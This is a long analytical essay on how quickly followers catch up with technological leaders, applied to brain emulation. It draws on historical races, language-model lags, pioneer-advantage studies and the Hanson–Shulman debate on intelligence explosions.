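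The followers were fast because the work was easy to copy. Bednorz and Müller had published the recipe, and hundreds of laboratories already had the equipment to mix the powders, bake them and test the result within days. Large budgets made little difference, and secrets were hard to keep for long. The manuscript that Chu's group sent to a journal named ytterbium instead of yttrium, which Chu blamed on a typing error. Rumours of an ytterbium compound soon reached rival laboratories. A group in Beijing found the yttrium compound independently within weeks.

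When an experiment is cheap to repeat, other laboratories can also refute false claims quickly. A Korean team announced a room-temperature superconductor called LK-99 in July 2023, and other laboratories had largely refuted the claim by mid-August. Investors in brain emulation would not have this check, because repeating the leader's experiment would cost billions of dollars.

### Language models

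In May 2020 OpenAI published a description of GPT-3, a language model about ten times larger than any earlier model of the same type. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) traces how others caught up. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months, by December 2020, but didn't publish the result for another year. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3, by a team at Meta, was finished in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's publication.

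DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers to build a model like GPT-3. But according to Rethink Priorities, the two companies had not realised how useful it would be, or how predictably language models improve as they get bigger. Publicity about GPT-3 did more than any other factor to speed up the followers. If OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and its earlier work on how models improve with size, another developer might have taken six months to make the same discoveries, with a plausible range of one to 18 months.

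The response to GPT-3 is good evidence for Hanson's claim that proof draws in rivals, but only a few groups could copy the model. The cost of computing was the main obstacle for the rest, followed by a shortage of people who had trained large models. Two years after GPT-3, Rethink Priorities knew of no university or small independent group that had made a similar model on its own. For groups that could do it, copying was much cheaper than the original work. Meta spent about $6 million on computing, including failed attempts, compared with about $49 million for OpenAI, and its core team had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25. Part of the saving came from newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient.

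OpenAI's next big advance, GPT-4, gave it a longer lead. OpenAI released the model in March 2023 with almost no information about how it was made. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and no model since has led for nearly as long. Epoch AI found that the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 arrived after 14 months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

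On 12 September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a newer kind of model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI explained that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning and that longer reasoning improved the results, but it hid the reasoning itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model about ten weeks later and released the finished version, R1, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1's preview. Live Science's *Chinese researchers just built an open-source rival to ChatGPT in 2 months* (2025) described R1's abilities as comparable to o1's. Investors reacted within days, and the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

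The lag was roughly twice as long by a stricter comparison. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran old and new models on the tests that mattered most in each period. DeepSeek's first version of R1 scored 12 points below o1-preview on their scale. A revised version closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. Open models later took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

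Estimates of the current gap also depend on the test. Epoch AI (2026) compared the leading closed models with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, on each day from January to late May 2026. The open models were four months behind on average if catching up means that the older closed model is not significantly better, and six months behind if the open model has to score higher. The most recent measurement, from October 2026, covers only cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts that gap at six to seven months.

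The gap looks wider on tests that developers haven't seen. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. US government testers also placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

All these figures count from the release of the leader's model, but developers often finish a model long before they release it. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. The first Chinese model to pass it came about 21 months after the end of training, rather than the 14 months counted from release. The same distinction applies in the Wrights' case, although their followers doubted the news for years, while OpenAI's followers waited months to hear it.

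The language-model race also gives a rough measure of how much followers gain from the leaders' work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the American leaders, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. The longer figure draws on an estimate that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, may make up about half of that lead. Chinese developers can also buy training data more cheaply once American companies have used it, and copy techniques those companies have already tested.

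The American companies are now trying to stop distillation, and the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow to nine months as a result. A wider gap would be further evidence that followers' access to the leader's work and to equipment matters as much as their enthusiasm.

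### What it usually takes to imitate a product

Famous inventions are unusual, so ordinary ones are a useful comparison. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) used figures from firms on the cost and time of legally imitating 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Imitation cost covered everything from applied research to the start of manufacturing and marketing. Imitation time ran from when the imitator began research to when its product went on sale.

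On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long, according to Mansfield (1984) in *R&D and Innovation*. The ratios varied a lot, and in about one case in seven imitation cost at least as much as the innovation, usually because the innovator had know-how that its rivals lacked. Patents gave little protection. In 23 of 33 cases they raised the cost of imitation by less than 20%, and rivals imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years.

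Even with a 30% saving, a long project still takes years. If the first emulation takes 15 years, a newcomer that starts on the day of the news and needs 70% of that time will finish 10.5 years later. If extra money triples its pace throughout, it will still need 3.5 years. So the study supports Hanson's argument about followers that have almost finished, but it suggests that those that start only when they hear the news have little chance of catching up soon.

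Even these figures may be too favourable to a follower in an emulation race. An imitator in the chemical or machinery industry can usually buy the product and take it apart. A follower could not buy the prototype emulation, and talking to it would reveal little about how its makers set the strength of its synapses. On the other hand, followers might spend more to catch up than the firms in the study did, because the prize could be worth a trillion dollars.

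Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed 650 research managers, who in most industries considered a head start and faster learning better protection for a new product than patents. In a separate survey, the median time needed to duplicate a major innovation was about two years with a patent and 16 months without one. A typical unpatented innovation took about ten months to duplicate. These times are close to Hanson's one year, but they describe established firms copying products in their own industry.

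### Races between the superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists when different countries first acquired several strategically important technologies. The table below covers six of them and gives the dates for the first two countries to acquire each. The dates are for first tests or flights, except in the last row, which gives years of deployment.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Lag |
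|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
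| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

The median lag is one year, the same as Hanson's figure, but it depends on what counts as a match. The Soviet device of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviet Union did not test a bomb comparable to the American one until November 1955. The first American in space made a suborbital flight, and the United States did not put a man in orbit until February 1962, ten months after the Soviet Union. Under these stricter definitions, the median lag rises to just over two years. Investors in emulation would also have to decide what counts as a match, because a second prototype that can chat but can't learn would match the first only loosely.

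We can't learn much about the effect of news from the shortest lags in the table either, because both countries were already well advanced. The United States launched its first satellite less than three months after the army got permission to try, using a rocket the army had been testing since 1956. Countries that still had to develop their own rockets took much longer. France became the third country to launch a satellite on its own rocket in 1965, eight years after the Soviet Union. China became the third to send a person into space in 2003, which was 42 years after the Soviet Union did.

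### Which of these races would emulation resemble?

The main cases compare as follows. For flight, the first match is Santos-Dumont's short hop in 1906 and the second is Blériot's Channel crossing. For o1, the two dates are for R1's first release and its revised version.

| Case | First success | Rivals convinced | Follower's match | Lag from success | Lag from belief | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
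| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4.1 years | 4.1 years | Making plutonium |
| Powered flight | December 1903 | August 1908 | November 1906, July 1909 | 2.9 or 5.6 years | 1 year for the later match | Disbelief, then control in the air |
| Superconductors | January 1986 | December 1986 | January 1987 | 1 year | 2 months | Publication and confirmation |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | May 2020 | December 2020 | 7 months | 7 months | Computing, and seeing the value |
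| o1 | September 2024 | September 2024 | January or May 2025 | 4 or 8.5 months | 4 or 8.5 months | Learning the training method |

Followers that already owned the equipment they needed, whether furnaces, aeroplanes or computers, caught up within a year of believing that the leader had succeeded. The Soviet Union had stolen plans but still had to build its reactors, so much of its four-year lag was work that money couldn't shorten. The lag for emulation therefore depends heavily on what the nearest rival already has when the leader succeeds.

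If computing is the last requirement to arrive, the language-model race is the best guide, because computing was also the main obstacle for most of GPT-3's followers. But emulation followers couldn't learn much from the leader's answers, as AI developers can. ChinaTalk describes a distillation campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges with an American company's models. Miller's imagined prototype would produce only a hundred hours of thought, enough to speak less than a million words. A model trained on those words would at best simulate the person, and the follower would still have no emulation. Chinese developers actually need six or seven months, but ChinaTalk estimates that they would need 13 to 14 without American help, and the longer period is therefore the better comparison.

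If scanning comes last, the race would be more like the race for the atomic bomb. A follower could know what to do with a scan of a human brain and still need years to make one, just as the Soviet Union knew what to do with plutonium but needed years to produce it. A new entrant could quite plausibly need four years, even with a government behind it.

The outcome is hardest to predict if cell models are the last component to be developed. If the leader published them and its rivals already had suitable scans, the race would resemble the one for superconductors, although testing an emulation would take weeks rather than an afternoon. If the leader kept them secret, its rivals would be somewhat like the developers trying to match GPT-4, who had far more staff and equipment than emulation projects have now.

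Disbelief in the first success could add years to any of these lags. The Wrights' rivals worked for nearly five years without much outside money. If investors doubted a prototype emulation for as long, its makers would stay ahead for those years plus the time their rivals then needed to catch up.

### The races that people forget

People remember these cases partly because somebody caught up. If nobody follows a first success for decades, historians tend to describe it as a single achievement, not as a race with a very long lag. The first Moon landing, in July 1969, was expensive, public and beyond doubt. The Soviet Union had been attempting one too, but its giant Moon rocket failed in all four test launches, and the programme was abandoned in the 1970s. No other country has landed people on the Moon in the 57 years since. Proof that a landing was possible did not lead another country to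 make one, because coming second was worth far less than coming first. A second emulation would be much more valuable than a second Moon landing if it could do paid work, but the difference would be smaller if the leader or cheaper AI had already taken the market.

Reusable rockets are a more troubling example for Hanson's view because they had an obvious commercial use. In December 2015 SpaceX landed the first stage of an orbital rocket upright so that it could fly the stage again. Anyone could watch the landing on video, and launch companies and governments had strong reasons to copy it. Yet the next company to land an orbital rocket's first stage this way was Blue Origin, in November 2025, almost ten years later. Some rivals at first doubted that reuse would save money. Many also had rockets whose engines could not restart or reduce thrust enough to land, so they had to design new ones.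 This is the retooling delay that Hanson set aside, and it lasted far longer than the two years in the earlier example.

The Dutch company ASML was for more than a decade the only seller of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the most advanced computer chips. Rivals could see what the machines did, and China badly wanted its own, but the machines depend on suppliers and skills that took decades to build up. Emulation would depend on specialised microscopes, tissue chemistry and trained staff, and a leader that controlled the best of these could have a similar advantage.

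The same problem appears on a smaller scale in Mansfield's sample, where about 40% of the patented products still had no imitator after four years. Famous races can also mislead in the other direction, because some had only one serious competitor. *Are you really in a race?* pairs the German bomb with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. An estimate of the usual lag based on the best-known races would include some rivals that were never close and leave out most of the leaders that nobody caught.

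## Who would first make an emulation cheaper than a human worker?

The first project to build a working emulation may find it too expensive to sell. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson thought the project's main task would then be to make the emulation cheaper, besides preparing to market it and perhaps hiring governments or assassins to slow its rivals. Sales could begin once an emulation cost substantially less than people in some profession earn.

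Running an emulation faster doesn't by itself make its work cheaper. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) assumed that cost rises roughly in proportion to speed, even at millions of times human speed. An emulation run ten times as fast would then do ten times as much work per hour at about ten times the cost, so each hour of thought would cost about the same. To make an emulation cheaper than a human worker, that cost per hour of thought has to fall below the worker's hourly wage.

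### Can a team cut costs without understanding the mind?

Hanson thought a few key insights would account for part of the early cost reduction of several orders of magnitude, but he expected most of the progress to come from many small improvements.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make an emulated mind several orders of magnitude more efficient without knowing enough to write an AI from scratch. Someone might copy a bird without understanding it, he argued, but it is a much stronger claim that they could also make the copy that much more efficient. He added that a team able to make a mind a thousand times cheaper without driving it insane would also be able to upgrade it. If he was right, the race to make emulations cheaper than human workers would soon become a race to build something smarter than people.

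Hanson replied that he was measuring savings relative to a first emulation, which would probably include far more detail than it needed. Similarly, a programmer emulating an old computer copies what its processor does with each bit and ignores the voltages inside the chip. If a first attempt had included the voltages, the programmer could drop them and save a great deal of computing without knowing what the old machine's programs were for.

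Hanson cited Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, in support, and it does say that early emulations may need more detail than later ones. It estimates that a model of the brain's electrical activity, with a separate compartment for roughly every synapse, needs about 10^22 operations per second. Tracking a hundred or so small molecules in finer compartments raises this to 10^25, while a network of simple spiking neurons needs only 10^18. So a team that started with the molecules and found that it could ignore them would cut the computing power it needed by a factor of 1,000. If it could then replace the detailed electrical model with simple spiking neurons, it would cut it by another factor of 10,000.

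Teams may also be able to simplify the neurons themselves. The Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond of a neuron's activity. A simplified model by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich takes 13, about 90 times fewer, and reproduces slightly more of the firing patterns on his checklist. These counts leave out the synapses, which account for most of the computation in a whole brain. Izhikevich found the shortcut by studying the mathematics of how a neuron fires, without having to understand the mind it belongs to. Custom chips also save money without requiring a theory of thought. The roadmap cites a study of climate modelling in which they cut costs 24- to 34-fold.

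These examples answer much of Yudkowsky's objection, but only for savings that don't change how the mind is organised. Once a team has found the simplest neurons and synapses that keep the emulation sane, it can save much more only by changing how the mind works, and his objection to savings of that kind is strong. Removing unnecessary chemistry also wouldn't teach anyone how to make a mind cleverer, so a thousandfold saving from removing it need not lead to the upgrades he predicted.

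The size of the easy savings depends on which requirement for the first emulation was met last. If it was computing power, the projects whose models needed the least of it could afford to try first. The winner would probably be a team that had guessed correctly what to leave out, so it would have less to remove afterwards. If it was cell models, computers would already be cheap and a team could include plenty of needless detail. Removing that detail could save a lot, but the team would have less need of the savings because its prototype might already be cheap enough to sell.

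Testing shortcuts raises a moral problem too, because every failure may leave a damaged mind. Yudkowsky said the process Hanson described would involve torture and murder. Hanson didn't think it was obviously wrong to experiment on a willing volunteer, or on oneself. If projects disagree similarly, the less scrupulous ones could test more shortcuts and cut their costs sooner.

### How much time would a follower have?

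Suppose a prototype costs $100,000 per hour of human-speed thought and the work it could do pays $50 an hour. Its cost has to fall 2,000-fold to break even. If easy savings cut the cost 100-fold, to $1,000 an hour, it still has to fall another 20-fold. That takes about 4.3 years if the cost halves every year.

A follower that is one year behind, and finds the same easy savings, has 3.3 years to reach $50 before the leader does. To succeed, it must halve its cost 1.3 times a year, compared with the leader's once a year. It could also make up the year by working at the leader's pace and finding one extra shortcut that halves the cost. So the leader can easily lose a one-year lead before it has a product for this market.

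Who gets there first depends heavily on how fast costs fall after the first success, and computing gives some idea of the range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price-performance of the hardware behind language models improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the total price of a given level of performance from a leading language model had been falling five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of about three. Early savings can be faster still. The AI Index 2025, quoted in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026), found that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about two years.

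| Yearly fall in cost | Leader's time to cut cost 20-fold | Time left for a follower one year behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (hardware alone) | 11.4 years | 10.4 years |
| Twofold (the example) | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Fivefold (language models, low end) | 1.9 years | 10 months |
| Tenfold (language models, high end) | 1.3 years | Under 4 months |

Rapid cost reductions favour the leader. If emulations became cheaper as quickly as language models have, a follower a year behind would have to work more than twice as fast as the leader to overtake it. The cost of emulations will probably fall more slowly, because a language-model developer can train a smaller model from scratch, while an emulation team has to preserve a particular person. Halving the cost each year is a reasonable middle figure, but even that would require a team to cut costs by about a third each year through its own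 work, in addition to the savings from cheaper hardware.

Cheaper hardware also narrows the leader's advantage, because both projects can buy the same chips on the same day. In the example, a follower that is always a year behind in know-how reaches $50 only about seven and a half months after the leader, because it can buy better chips than the leader had at the same stage.

The outcome also depends on which profession the emulation replaces. At $1,000 an hour, it costs only 3.3 times as much as a lawyer who charges $300, and the leader could match the lawyer's price in about 1.7 years. A follower would have just under nine months to reach that price first. The leader is therefore much more likely to make the first sale than to be the first to reach $50 an hour, which comes 2.6 years later and opens a far larger market.

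Both targets may fall. Hanson predicted in 2012 that wages would fall to the cost of the machines competing with human workers. If AI or a rival's emulations had already cut the price of the $50 work to $5, a project would need another 3.3 years to match it, with its costs halving every year.

### Why the first seller may be a different project

The University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, generally considered the first working mainframe computer. Remington Rand made the first sale, of a Univac to the US Census Bureau in 1951. IBM didn't enter the market until 1953, but dominated it by 1955. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis 1993) uses this case to distinguish the "product pioneer", which makes the first working model, from the "market pioneer", which makes the first sale.

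Hanson expected emulations to follow a similar course. The first team to reach high fidelity might not be the first to sell, and the first to sell might not be the first to reach very low costs, which would bring in much more revenue. Reaching high fidelity takes neuroscientists and good scans, while cutting costs takes managers who can organise thousands of small improvements and suppliers who can deliver enough chips. Hanson gave the example of Doug Engelbart, who foresaw the broad features of modern computer tools but couldn't turn this foresight into success for his own team.

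Suppliers that aren't ready can also hold back a leader. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) describes a study of the machines that print computer chips. Firms that were first with a new generation failed when other companies hadn't yet solved problems with the masks and light-sensitive coatings the machines needed. An emulation might similarly need a good virtual body and office before anyone would hire it.

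Hanson thought it could also take months or years to win regulators' approval, learn how to sell emulations and persuade customers to reorganise their work around them. In his 1994 essay, he suggested starting with jobs such as writing novels or doing mathematics, which need little contact with the physical world. He thought people learn most other jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues, so even a fast emulation couldn't master them from books. The first seller would have to pay for much of this persuasion and training, while a follower could arrive after regulators had written their rules and customers knew what they wanted.

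Selling emulations also creates new opportunities for leaks. Lieberman and Montgomery cite Mansfield's finding that detailed knowledge of a new product and how to make it usually reaches rivals within about a year of its launch. An emulation is itself a file, and Hanson warned in 1994 that losing a single copy to pirates might lead to millions of illegal copies. A rival that obtained one would have the result of all the leader's cost-cutting, including thousands of small improvements that no departing employee could remember.

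Shulman described how the leader could earn money more safely by keeping its emulations on its own computers and selling only what they produced, such as music, games and books, without telling buyers who had made them. That would protect the file, but it would exclude customers who wanted to keep confidential work on their own machines. Hanson thought the revenue would tempt a project to sell even if doing so increased the risk of leaks. A follower with fewer secrets to lose would have even less reason to wait, so a rival might make the first sale if the leader was cautious.

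### How often do pioneers stay in front?

Marketing researchers have long disagreed about how much a firm gains by being first. Surveys in the 1980s found that pioneers had an average market share of about 30%, well above that of later entrants, but they covered only firms that had survived. They also relied on firms to describe themselves, and 52% of those in one large database claimed to be pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used books and magazines, many of them written while each market was young, and identified the first seller in 36 product categories, from chewing gum to personal computers.

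Forty-seven percent of these pioneers had failed, and their average market share, counting failures as zero, was 10%. Only four of the 36 still led their markets. In the categories that began after the Second World War, pioneers typically led for just five years. The failure rate was 67% for durable goods and 28% for non-durable ones. Golder and Tellis attribute this difference to faster technological change in durable goods.

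In nine of the categories Golder and Tellis list, at least two years passed between the first working model and the first sale. This count excludes the telephone, which has several claimed inventors. In six of the nine, they name a first seller other than the maker of the first working model. One of the six is doubtful, because Raytheon, which built the first microwave oven, already owned Amana when Amana made what they count as the first sale. Nine cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that a long period of cost-cutting gives other firms a real chance to sell first.

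The video recorder is probably the closest parallel to Hanson's scenario. Ampex introduced a practical machine in 1956 and sold it to television stations for about $50,000. Golder and Tellis date its first consumer model to 1963. But other companies made the recorder cheap, and the eventual leader in the American home market was RCA, which in 1977 began selling a Matsushita-made model for about $1,000.

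Golder and Tellis classed Xerox as a follower because 3M had sold a copying machine nine years earlier. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copiers, which they consider a separate market. Golder and Tellis argue that with narrower categories, almost any successful firm could count as the pioneer of its own niche. For emulations, the broad definition seems more useful, since the question is whether the maker of the first costly version also makes the cheap one. But Xerox used a different process from 3M's, so its success is weak evidence about how followers fare when they copy a leader's method.

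The definition of failure is also open to dispute. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported the objection that the 47% failure rate was too high, because many start-ups disappear when their owners sell them at a profit. Golder and Tellis counted a pioneer as a failure if its brand left the market, whatever its owners had earned, and acknowledged that they hadn't measured profits. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study in which pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. If an emulation project earned trillions for a decade before losing its lead, being first would still have been worthwhile.

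A more serious problem is that Golder and Tellis compare pioneers with "early leaders", later entrants chosen because they led the market as it began to grow. Firms chosen this way would be expected to fail less often. Their failure rate was 8%, against 47% for pioneers, and they entered an average of 13 years later, or five years later in post-war markets. A fairer comparison would include the followers that never led. In new American markets for industrial goods between the 1960s and the 1980s, 66% of pioneers survived at least ten years, against 48% of early followers. Much of this advantage came from the time before any competitor arrived, and the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to seven when survival is counted from the first competitor's entry.

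A pioneer can have better prospects than any single rival and still probably lose its lead to one of them. Golder and Tellis examined about ten brands per category and found that 11% of pioneers still led, which is close to the one-in-ten chance of picking the leader at random. For investors choosing between projects, being first may be a small advantage or none. The number of rivals matters more in judging whether the first project will dominate.

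Several features of emulations would help followers. According to *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, pioneers do better in markets where buyers want variety, and worse where buyers care most about quality and where later entrants can use better technology. Lieberman and Montgomery add that rivals can easily overtake a pioneer when products improve quickly and customers largely agree on which is best. Most employers would want the same thing, a sane, competent worker at the lowest price, and a follower could design its emulation for newer chips from the start.

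A pioneer can still stay ahead if it keeps improving its product. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) describes how Gillette overtook Star, the pioneer of safety razors, through repeated innovation. Gillette then kept its lead in the same way, even when its new razors took sales from its old ones. *First to Market, First to Fail*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, lists persistence, commitment and innovation among the causes of lasting leadership, though these qualities are easier to recognise in a firm that has already won.

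The leader's best protection against cheaper rivals might be the experience its emulations gain at work. After two years, an emulated accountant would know a client's books, staff and habits, and the client would lose that knowledge by switching to a rival's emulation. The leader could probably keep such clients while charging somewhat more than its rivals, but not if a rival's emulations were twenty times cheaper.

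## Could the leader use its own emulations to pull away?

A project whose emulations are cheap enough to hire out could also use them in its own laboratory to design better emulations. Carl Shulman's main reply to Hanson, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), is based on this possibility. It is the strongest argument against Hanson's view that leads would stay small.

### When a copy costs less than an engineer

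The thousands of people in Shulman's imagined project would learn a great deal while building a working prototype and would then keep cutting its cost. Eventually an hour of an emulated engineer's work would cost less than an hour of a human engineer's. To add staff, the project would do better to copy its best engineer than to recruit another. If no copy had the right expertise, one could study the subject at high speed and then be copied. The project's research would then depend on how many computers it had rather than how many experts it could find.

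Each improvement in efficiency would let the same computers run more emulated engineers, who would find the next improvement sooner. Shulman thought this effect would be weak with few computers, and that the growing difficulty of the work might cancel it out. With many computers, he expected an "intelligence explosion", a burst of progress that feeds on itself. A few thousand people of mixed ability would still have been making good progress when emulations became cheap enough. Millions of copies of the most able people should make far more progress, even if each extra researcher added less than the last.

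The prototype is much too expensive to employ as an engineer, so the feedback can't start with it. In the earlier example, easy savings bring the cost of an emulation down to $1,000 an hour, and it halves every year after that. It reaches $200, a plausible rate for a senior engineer, after about 2.3 years. Until then the leader gains nothing by copying its staff, and a follower can still overtake it. Shulman accepted this and told Hanson that he meant the first project with cost-effective emulations, not necessarily the project that made the first emulation.

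### What a head start is worth

Shulman described the process with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving emulations. The hardware base, *h*, is the amount of computing the project has. The efficiency level, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge therefore grows at the rate

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*).

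Shulman didn't specify how efficiency depends on knowledge, and a reader of the post asked whether somebody could explain the passage with equations. A simple choice is *e* = *c* × *s*^*a*, where *c* is a constant and *a* measures the return to research: 1% more knowledge raises efficiency by about *a*%. If *a* isn't exactly 1, the solution is

*s*(*t*) = [*s*₀^(1−*a*) + (1 − *a*)*hct*]^(1/(1−*a*)),

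where *s*₀ is the knowledge at the start. If *a* is 1, knowledge grows exponentially, as *s*₀ × exp(*hct*).

Suppose two projects have the same hardware, the follower is *T* years behind, and neither learns from the other. The follower repeats the leader's history *T* years later, so the lag in calendar time never changes. The ratio of the leader's knowledge to the follower's depends on *a*. If *a* is below 1, growth slows and the ratio falls towards 1. If *a* is 1, the ratio stays at exp(*hcT*). If *a* is above 1, the leader's knowledge would become infinite on a definite date, and the ratio grows without limit as that date approaches. No real project could have infinite knowledge, so the equation must fail before that date, but the leader may already be too far ahead by then for this to help the follower.

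Suppose the leader starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge (the work of 2,000 people over five years) and enough hardware to run 10,000 emulated engineers. The follower reaches the same point a year later. The table shows the leader's knowledge as a multiple of the follower's.

| Time since the leader started | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
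| 1.5 years | 2.0 | 2.7 | 9 |
| 1.9 years | 1.8 | 2.7 | 121 |
| 5 years | 1.4 | 2.7 | Infinite after 2 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 | 2.7 | Infinite after 2 years |

Shulman thought a steady doubling time would be an unlikely coincidence, because it would need a particular efficiency function for each amount of hardware. In this version, the doubling time is steady with any amount of hardware as long as *a* is 1, and more hardware only shortens it. With the hardware in the example, knowledge doubles about every eight months. With ten times as much, it doubles every 25 days, which most people would call an explosion. Giving both projects ten times the hardware also raises the ratio between them from 2.7 to about 22,000, because the leader gets much more done in its year alone.

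The amount of hardware matters even when *a* is below 1. Suppose both projects can run a million engineers at the start instead of 10,000, and *a* is 0.5. When the follower begins, the leader already has 2,600 times its original knowledge and runs its emulations 51 times as efficiently. Because of diminishing returns, the ratio still falls to about 1.2 after ten years. But the leader is far ahead for a year or two, and could use that time to buy up computers or obstruct its rivals, so followers might no longer be free to compete by the time the lead fades.

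### More computers for the follower, and leaks

In the model, knowledge depends only on hardware multiplied by time. A follower that starts *T* years late with *m* times the leader's hardware therefore catches up *mT*/(*m* − 1) years after the leader started, whatever the value of *a*. A follower one year behind catches up two years after the leader started if it has twice the hardware, and eleven years after if it has 10% more. If *a* is above 1, the leader may run away before then. In the example with *a* at 1.5, the leader runs away after two years, so a follower one year behind needs more than double the leader's hardware to catch up in time.

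A permanent hardware lead also keeps the ratio above 1. If *a* is 0.5 and the leader always has ten times as much computing power, its knowledge tends towards 100 times the follower's. Because a head start alone fades under diminishing returns, Shulman's argument depends heavily on whether being first gives the leader more computers.

Spillover helps the follower. Suppose once the follower has started, it absorbs the leader's extra knowledge at a rate of 50% a year. If *a* is 1 and hardware is equal, the ratio falls from 2.7 to 1.6 in the first year and to 1.3 in the second. In that case, any steady leak, however slow, eventually removes the lead. If *a* is 1.5, the same leak makes the ratio after 1.9 years about 11 instead of 121, but the leader still pulls away because a leak at a fixed rate can't keep up with research that is speeding up.

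*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI competition, also has a follower that advances partly by its own research and partly by learning from the leader. The follower starts six months behind. The paper distinguishes this lag from the catch-up time, which is how many months the leader could stop work and still be ahead. The two are the same in the simple model with equal hardware, but they can differ when the follower has fewer computers and relies on the leader's discoveries. Such a follower might be only six months behind yet need much longer to close the gap by itself.

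Leaks can also speed up the whole field. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, simulated groups of AI laboratories whose discoveries feed back into their research. When three laboratories share little, the gaps between them gradually widen. In a scenario where three laboratories share a lot, none could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they can because each builds on the others' improvements. The first laboratory in the open group to get from human-level to far more capable AI takes 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years in the closed group, even though the open group puts in less effort. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they aren't forecasts. Followers in such a network would have a better chance of keeping up, but everybody would have less time to react.

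So far, AI developers seem to catch up where they are weak. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compared successive models from 12 developers across several categories of task. A developer that was ten points further behind the best rival in a category tended to gain about 4.8 points more there with its next release. Part of this may be chance, since a developer with an unluckily low score will usually do better next time. But the pattern held after the researchers adjusted for each model's overall strength.

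### Workers at wholesale prices

Hanson called Shulman's argument "a basic economic confusion". He wrote that selling emulations for more than they cost makes a project rich but no better at finding cheaper designs, and that anyone else with money can pay for research too. Yudkowsky replied that the leader would use the emulations themselves as researchers, so the project with the cheapest emulations would also get the cheapest research.

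Hanson answered that the true cost of putting an emulation in the laboratory is its opportunity cost, the rent a customer would have paid for it. Yudkowsky still thought the leader would get its emulations "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage would snowball. Hanson replied that if firms gained much by supplying themselves at wholesale prices, they would form large cooperatives to do it. In practice, he said, conglomerates suffer from clumsy internal pricing and usually work better when their owners break them up.

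Either man can be right, depending on how easily the leader can get more computers. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $50 an hour to run and customers pay $200. If the leader has a fixed number of computers, all working for customers, moving one engineer into the laboratory costs $200 an hour in lost revenue. A rival pays a human engineer the same amount, so the leader has no advantage. But if the leader can rent more computers at $50 an hour, it can keep all its customers and run extra engineers for $50 an hour each, employing four times as many researchers as its rival for the same money.

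The project usually couldn't hire out the extra engineer for $200 as well, because a seller with no competitors has to cut its price to find more customers, and the cut applies to the existing ones too. It maximises its profit by adding engineers until one more would bring in only the $50 that it costs. The opportunity cost of using that engineer for research is then $50, however much customers are paying. Ordinary firms have little reason to form Hanson's cooperatives because they buy most of their supplies from competing sellers at close to cost. But a project that was the only source of cheap emulations could use them at cost while its customers paid much more.

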